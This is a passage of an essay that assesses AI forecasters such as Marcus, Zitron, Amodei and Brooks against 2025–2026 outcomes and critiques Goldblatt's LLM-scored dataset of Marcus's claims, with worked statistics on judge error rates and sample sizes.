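On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025, and lost $2.5 trillion in value. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that new governors would slow the building of data centers, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to borrow. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15% during the day.

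Marcus wrote that day that the bubble "may finally have popped". He published his five predictions the next morning in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday* (Marcus, 2026).

Shares kept falling for two weeks. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia after reports about his personal conduct added to the fall. He reversed the resignation later that month. Marcus reported that by 13 November, Nvidia had lost 29% in six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%. Tangermann (2026) recounted in *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* that the Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

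Prices then partly recovered. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) put the Nasdaq at about 24,130 on 27 November, and the index reached 24,800 on 1 December. Three days later it fell back to 24,187, and Nvidia lost almost 8% in a day. The Nasdaq was still about 4% above its level at the end of 2025. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, up from $965 billion in May.

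Other observers also saw a bubble. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN, "It's already a bubble", and pointed to the huge sums going into AI infrastructure (Landymore (2026), *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). The economist Dean Baker thought the bubble was deflating but allowed for a partial recovery (Baker (2026), *The AI Bubble*).

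The causes of the fall only partly match what Marcus had predicted. He had argued since 2023 that unreliable models would lead to poor profits and that investors would eventually notice. The election and Huang's troubles had little to do with that argument, and he wrote of the Huang affair that "None of this was on my bingo card" (Marcus, 2026). The drop on 4 December fits his argument better, since it was partly caused by news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. Oracle and CoreWeave fell too. *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he had named both, along with Nvidia, as companies that could be dragged down by trouble with an OpenAI share sale.

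None of this changes the verdicts for 2025, because valuations rose that year. Marcus has conceded that they stayed high "a *lot* longer than I expected". A collapse this year would most help his forecast from late 2025, which named 2026 as the likely year. The fall so far left the Nasdaq slightly up for the year, so it is not yet a collapse. If a deeper one comes before the end of December, Marcus will deserve real credit for that forecast, but much less for the one he made in 2023. Even then, as Luu argues, a crash would mainly change who makes money from AI, and the models would be just as capable as before.

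## Scoring a whole archive with language models

Most of the verdicts so far depend on which forecasts someone chose to score. Marcus chose the items for his annual lists, and Luu's smaller review of Zitron started from predictions ChatGPT picked. One way to avoid this selection bias is to score everything a writer has published. Few people would read hundreds of old posts to do that, but a language model can do it for little money.

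Dave Goldblatt used language models to score the archive of Marcus's newsletter in March 2026. The title of *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* states Goldblatt's conclusion about the claims that the evidence could settle. His dataset works well as an index to what Marcus has written, but it doesn't measure Marcus's forecasting well because many entries aren't forecasts and no human checked the verdicts.

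### 2,218 claims

Goldblatt had Claude extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts published from May 2022 onward and score each one against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. In a separate pass, ChatGPT scored 164 broader themes using AI companies' own documents. Goldblatt answered questions about the method on Hacker News, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. He also used Claude's verdicts in an essay about the results for his newsletter, *Dave's Quick Hits*. Marcus does not seem to have replied.

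Goldblatt said in the discussion that Claude marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported (about 68 claims) and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted (about 26 claims).

The bubble figure looks plausible because it agrees with the four-level scale, on which three of Marcus's eight bubble calls (38%) were false by the end of 2025. But the agreement may be partly luck. Each record has a field for the claim's deadline, and it is blank in both records that a critic quoted. Events can't contradict an undated forecast of a crash, so each of the 26 contradicted claims must have had a deadline or been a claim that the crash was already under way, unless Claude got it wrong.

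Goldblatt called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction" and was more interested in the differences between groups of claims. Marcus's specific technical criticisms held up well. His claims that deep learning was hitting a wall held up worst, and he made them more often even as the evidence against them grew.

### Verdicts without evidence

A commenter called latexr quoted the dataset's notes, "All verdicts are LLM-scored, not human-verified", and said the whole thing could be "slop". Goldblatt accepted the criticism but replied that the two passes agreed on the clearest groups, such as security flaws and the bubble. He asked readers to report any mistakes they found, but latexr refused to do work that Goldblatt should have done himself.

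Reader reports would help fix individual verdicts, but they can't show how many unreported verdicts are wrong, because readers mostly check verdicts they already doubt and rarely write in about correct ones.

Another commenter, dvt, asked what evidence Claude had used. One of the supported claims was that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software mislead customers, potentially causing accidents and deaths. Goldblatt said that real evidence existed, including investigations by the US road-safety regulator, but admitted that the dataset contained none of it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" He called the dataset "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

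A source and a definition stored in the record would also have let anyone see why a weaker objection fails. Claude had supported Marcus's claim that "Level 2" self-driving was nowhere close to handling real-world complexity, and dvt thought Waymo would disagree. Level 2 systems need a human driver to supervise them at all times, and Waymo's taxis have no driver, so their success doesn't contradict the claim.

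ChatGPT's pass did use explicit sources, but they came from the companies Marcus was criticizing. When dvt asked why OpenAI's blog would ever confirm that OpenAI is bad, Goldblatt answered that he meant this pass only as a conservative cross-check. It works well for some claims, since a company's admission of a security flaw is strong evidence that the flaw exists. It is much less useful for judging whether the same company is overvalued.

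### What the totals count

The commenter cortesi read the supported claims and found many of them "vague, banal, obvious, or just opinion". One was Marcus's statement that "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is correct but is a description rather than a forecast.

Descriptions can also lower a writer's score unfairly, because they go out of date. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped holding or become much weaker. If Marcus correctly described a weakness of the models of 2022 and developers fixed it in 2024, a scorer using the evidence of March 2026 could still mark him wrong.

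A commenter who defended Marcus said the data showed him becoming more accurate every year. He may have been, but his recent descriptions have also had less time to go out of date. A more critical commenter thought Marcus had learned to criticize language models only where most people already agreed with him. The yearly totals don't show which of these explanations is right.

Repetition distorts the totals too. Suppose a writer makes 20 different claims, 10 of them true, and repeats one of the true ones until it has appeared 60 times. The dataset then has 79 entries, 69 of them true, and the writer's measured accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. Repeating a false claim would lower it, so repetition can hurt Marcus's score as well as help it. The effect could be large in his case, since anyone who publishes 474 posts on one subject will repeat himself a good deal.

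Some complaints about Marcus's record would not show up in any count of his claims. The commenter logicprog objected that Marcus says little about what the models have achieved. An omission isn't a false claim, so it doesn't lower his score here, even if it misleads readers.

### Can a language model judge claims about language models?

Goldblatt thought the "real weakness" was that a language model was scoring claims about language models, and said he had no clean answer. If Claude is right that such models are unreliable, its own verdicts are open to doubt. Those verdicts might also be biased, either in favor of the industry that made Claude or toward familiar criticisms of that industry.

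The evidence on models as judges is mixed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong statistical conclusion if they used a model to label their texts. Even with the best models tested, the conclusion was wrong about a third of the time. The risk was only 5% for detecting humor but over 65% for classifying ideology or the way a text frames an issue, at least with some models. Judging many of Marcus's claims seems closer to classifying ideology than to detecting humor. The risk was no lower on tasks that looked easy because human labelers agreed with each other.

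Newer models are much better, but they can still produce impressive totals that experts find unreliable. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts quickly found that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. One supposed error was a claim that simulations matched observations. An astrophysicist thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence.

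Models do better when a question has a definite answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of 12 models from three companies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian magazine *N + 1*, reports that models were better than people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, and that Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

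The closest test to scoring a forecaster is in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). It used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions about late 2025, and other agents to search the web for the outcomes in January 2026. An expert checked a random 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors, so the error rate across all the answers was probably between 1.6% and 9.8%.

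That is good enough for most purposes, but these questions were written with precise criteria, and most of Marcus's claims were not. The expert thought 3 of the 100 questions had no valid answer, and the agents recognized only one of them, which accounts for two of their four errors. Such errors would matter more for Marcus's bubble calls, because half of them cannot be scored, and a judge that often failed to recognize this would get many of them wrong.

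Bosse and colleagues also found that copies of one model tended to make the same mistakes. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with identical instructions gave different answers on 70 questions, while a third copy with different instructions differed from each of them on about 100. Goldblatt was therefore right to use a second company's model, but the check would have been stronger if ChatGPT had scored the same 2,218 claims.

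### Repairing the dataset

Goldblatt could reuse his records. Each claim in them already has a type label, such as "descriptive" or "causal", so the first fix is to keep only the claims about the future.

The next step is to merge repeats. Two claims should count as one if the same event would settle both. Two undated warnings of a crash are therefore one forecast, while forecasts of a crash in 2025 and in 2026 count separately. Bosse and colleagues automated a similar step, using software to group similarly worded questions and a language model to pick out the true duplicates.

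Each remaining forecast then needs scoring criteria. Human scorers already know how old forecasts turned out, so an older language model could write the criteria instead, working from the original post with no web access and with training data that end before the outcome. Writing criteria would also show which forecasts are too vague to score. Bosse and colleagues were strict about this and kept only 1,499 of the 14,073 questions their agents had drafted.

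Finally, every verdict needs its evidence next to it. Here is what a repaired record might look like for one of Marcus's forecasts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | AI valuations may start to fall in 2025 |
| Published | January 2025 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2025 |
| Criteria | False if OpenAI and Nvidia are both worth more at their last valuation of 2025 than at their last of 2024 |
| Evidence | OpenAI rose from $157 billion to $500 billion, and Nvidia from $3.3 trillion to $4.5 trillion (with links and saved copies of the sources) |
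| Verdict | False |
| Repeats | Links to other posts with the same forecast |

Even a perfect dataset would need a benchmark. About 71% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved had the answer "no", and the rate on Metaculus is similar, so a skeptic could be "more right than wrong" on such questions just by answering "no" every time.

### How many verdicts to check by hand

A hand check of a random sample is the best answer to the circularity problem, because it measures the model's errors whatever their cause. Suppose someone picks 200 claims at random, scores them without looking at Claude's verdicts, and agrees with Claude on 150. The best estimate is that 75% of all the verdicts hold up. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

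1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

So the true share is probably between 69% and 81%. The expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes for each, which gives a rough idea of the work involved:

| Claims checked | Margin of error if 75% hold up | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 11 |
| 100 | 8 points | 22 |
| 200 | 6 points | 43 |
| 400 | 4 points | 87 |
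| All 2,218 | None from sampling | 481 |

Checking 200 claims is sensible, since it takes about a week and doubling the number gains only two points. But a random 200 would include only about 11 claims about hallucinations and 6 about the bubble, far too few to draw conclusions about either group. Checking all 63 bubble claims would be better and would take about 14 hours.

If 75% of the verdicts hold up, that doesn't mean Marcus was right 75% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a model's raw totals are usually biased, and that a hand-checked sample can correct them. Take the 57% of hallucination claims that Claude supported. Suppose a hand check shows that Claude supports 90% of the claims that deserve it, but also 30% of those that don't. The corrected share is:

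(0.57 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

With those invented but realistic error rates, most of the claims would no longer be supported. The correction works badly if the model can barely tell good claims from bad ones. If the two rates were 60% and 40%, a 2-point error in the raw share would move the corrected share by 10 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns of a problem in comparing AI models that arises when comparing groups of claims. Claude may score claims about hallucinations more generously than claims about the bubble, so Goldblatt would need to measure its error rates separately for each group before concluding that Marcus is better on one subject than on the other.

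## Comparing the skeptics with other forecasters

A forecaster's record is hard to judge without comparing it with the records of others who answered the same questions. On the five questions about 2025 in the table below, skeptics did better than AI executives in predicting that AGI and reliable office agents would not arrive. Almost everyone underestimated revenue. The best forecasts of technical progress came from people who gave numbers, which the skeptics rarely did.

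The executives are Musk, Altman, Amodei and Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce. Informed people disputed all of their forecasts at the time. Most of the numbers come from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, around the time Marcus was writing his list. Verdicts are in brackets.

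| Question about 2025 | Skeptics | Enthusiasts | Forecasters who gave numbers | Outcome by 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive? | Marcus: no (true) | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of the year (false) | Manifold traders in April: 5% chance | No |
| Will agents do ordinary office work? | Marcus: they will stay unreliable outside narrow uses (true) | Altman: the first agents may "join the workforce" (partly true). Benioff: a "digital labor revolution" is coming (cannot be scored) | Not in the survey | Agents spread in programming but struggled with most other work |
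| How high will test scores go? | Zitron: no sign that models can do "significantly more" (false) | A user of X: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard expert test (false) | Survey: 88% on a programming test, 40% on a math test | 37.2% on the expert test, 80.9% on programming, 40.7% on math |
| How much revenue will AI companies have? | Zitron: competition will hamper OpenAI's growth (false) | OpenAI: $12.7 billion for the year (true) | Survey: $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $13.07 billion for OpenAI over the year; $30.4 billion for all three at December's rate |
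| How much code will AI write? | Not on Marcus's list | Amodei: 90% by September (false) | Not in the survey | About half at Anthropic in October, by one estimate |

### Musk, Altman and Benioff

Musk's April 2024 forecast was already earlier than his previous one, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). During 2025 he moved the date back. Taylor quotes him predicting AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure". Postponing a forecast every year has much the same effect as leaving out the date, except that each missed deadline counts against the forecaster.

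People tend to drop the hedge from Altman's forecast. He wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) turns this into a forecast of "fully autonomous AIs", which obviously failed. Retellings of Zitron's essay on OpenAI's survival also dropped its qualifications.

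In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025*, Newport also thinks Altman was wrong. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had said that ChatGPT would start doing things like filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. That is only one example, but it fits what Radical Ventures and others found about web agents that year.

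In programming, though, the first agents arguably did join the workforce, so Altman's forecast is partly true. Newport writes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already good at programming before 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI released both agents during that year. By September, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Benioff thought the "digital labor revolution" would be worth trillions of dollars, but he gave no deadline.

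### Ninety percent of code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs* (2025) adopts the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own.

That October, Amodei told Benioff in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research, relying partly on conversations with employees, estimated that the model wrote closer to 50% of the code that went into shared projects. The share would be nearer 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away, but few people would have understood the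 forecast that way. In September, The Information had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and its answer began with an F.

Redwood Research suggests treating the forecast as a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. It didn't, so the Brier score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42. Someone who had put the chance at 30% would have scored 0.09.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Amodei was off by months, not years. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Cherny has an interest in saying so, and Redwood Research had judged an employee's earlier claim of 90% to be false. But the blogger John Gruber, who has no such interest, had set a reminder to revisit the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he instead concludes that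 AI may well be writing 90% of lines of code in general, and probably more.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI helps, though. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who have AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive as before, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### Skeptics who made few dated forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, used to write mostly about existing products in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. In 2025 they renamed it *AI as Normal Technology*, after their essay of the same title, and turned to AI's effects over the medium term. Their main forecast is that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, over "decades". That forecast cannot be scored for a long time, and they made very few others that anyone could check by the end of 2025.

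In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made one narrower forecast, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This forecast has no deadline either, so it cannot be scored, but it was risky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extrapolate trends in AI had long expected it to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

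In 2025 the evidence favored Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of Metaculus's regular comparisons between professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals' lead grew from 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In 2026 their forecast began to look much weaker. Astral Codex Ten describes people whose AI forecasters were beating prediction markets by wide margins, and treats their accounts as credible. The profits came from all kinds of questions, so they don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about geopolitics, but they make it harder to defend.

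Newport made even fewer forecasts. In his August 2025 article, he asked what would happen if AI stopped improving, but he didn't predict that it would. He wrote his review of the year in agents after the outcome was known, so it doesn't count as a forecast. He ends the review with "Enough of the predictions" and says he would rather react to what AI can already do. That is a reasonable policy for a journalist, but it gives readers no forecasts to check.

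Some less prominent doubters did give dates. Taylor lists a forecast by Daniel Jeffries that AI would not, within a year or two, be able to do any job a human can do. Another, by Taylor G. Lunt, is that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Lunt also predicts that AI will not let developers make a game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027. These forecasts weren't due by the cut-off, but Lunt's will be worth checking because they directly contradict *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

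In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), two colleagues disagree. Jasper Jackson writes that he hates to agree with Zitron but thinks a crash is "highly likely". Shakeel Hashim expects the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic to "continue to soar". Each signed his own forecast, so the newsletter can't claim credit for whichever one turns out to be right.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

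Brooks, a skeptic, made his forecasts easy to check by giving dates for dozens of possible events in a 2018 list. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never changed the original wording and only adds comments about what happened.

He also tries to stick to subjects he knows. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then worth more than $12,000, would fall to $200, but decided he had no basis for a forecast. He admits mistakes in his own field, too. He had expected companies to deploy conversational agents with a long-term grasp of context in 2025, and now says he was too optimistic.

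The weakness of Brooks's method is that most of his forecasts give a "no earlier than" date, so they are wrong only if the event happens too soon, and still count as right if it never happens. He is aware of this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says he was "wildly optimistic" about people on Mars, but still expects to mark those forecasts as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

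Brooks also scores himself, sometimes generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this forecast, although they use deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked, even within part of a major US city, before 2032. Many people would say that Waymo already does this.

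Brooks puts cases like Waymo's in a category called "hemming and hawing", which covers achievements that seem to have come early but still depend on people behind the scenes, such as the staff who guide Waymo's cars remotely when they get stuck. His point about the staff is fair, but it would be more convincing if he had written the rule in 2018 instead of seven years later. In the summer of 2026 he also scored seven forecasts before their dates had arrived. One was that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He is probably right, but he didn't need to score it 18 months early.

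### The survey

Most of the AI Digest respondents expected a lot from AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior in the field. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents could also give 80% confidence ranges, about 80% of which should have contained the right answer.

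| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
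| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The test-score forecasts are good, especially since most of the scores had to rise a long way. But the near-perfect result on FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and roughly 10% too high afterward, so the errors partly canceled out.

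On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Similar reasoning may have hurt the forecasts about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three counted as yes, so the average Brier score is:

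(0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but skill at forecasting test scores may not carry over to other subjects.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because the survey gave an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, which made the starting point too low. The three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, while Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure.

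Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In a review posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site, she wrote that her forecasts had been slightly too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, but that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question. She forecast $17 billion, almost four times her starting figure. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $24 billion, still a fifth too low.

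The journalist Dylan Matthews once dismissed people who worried about advanced AI, but now thinks they deserve more attention. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews (2026) calls the forecasts for 2025 by Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, "very, very accurate". That is fair for test scores, but Cotra also expected that AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a top journal in math or theoretical computer science at the end of 2026. AI was proving dozens of theorems that summer, so her forecast already looks too cautious.

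### Do skeptics and enthusiasts make opposite mistakes?

On reliability and capability, skeptics and optimists have often erred in opposite directions, so readers could take a position between them. Altman and Benioff expected too much of office agents, while Zitron expected too little of reasoning models.

Forecasters can expect fast progress without overrating today's products. *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory "but in practice unreliable", which is very close to Marcus's prediction. The survey tests this more directly. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the test-score questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

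Zitron and the survey respondents both underestimated revenue, although the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. OpenAI's own forecast came closest, at about 3% too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the company's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular summary of the debate is that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the pessimists expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports this but that revenue may be an exception. I think revenue is a serious exception, since customers were paying almost twice as much as the optimists had expected.

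Spending on AI has also surprised some enthusiasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. According to Matthews, the total was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. His other forecasts have a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of eight as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

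Both camps also tend to expect the event they favor too soon. Musk was early on AGI and Amodei on AI-written code, while Marcus and Zitron were early on a crash. *AI 2027* has since estimated that progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as it predicted. Even Brooks was a little too optimistic overall. State of AI Report (2026) attributes most of its own misses to timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until 2022.

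The same report provides a benchmark for the skeptics' hit rates. Of its 69 forecasts for the years after 2018, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Its hit rate is 57% if each partly right forecast counts as half. By the same rule, Marcus gets 83% on the 23 items in his 2025 list that are clear enough to score. The gap is mostly because State of AI Report made harder predictions, deliberately favoring unlikely events such as a particular takeover falling through. It did worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38%, and Marcus and Zitron also did badly on investment.
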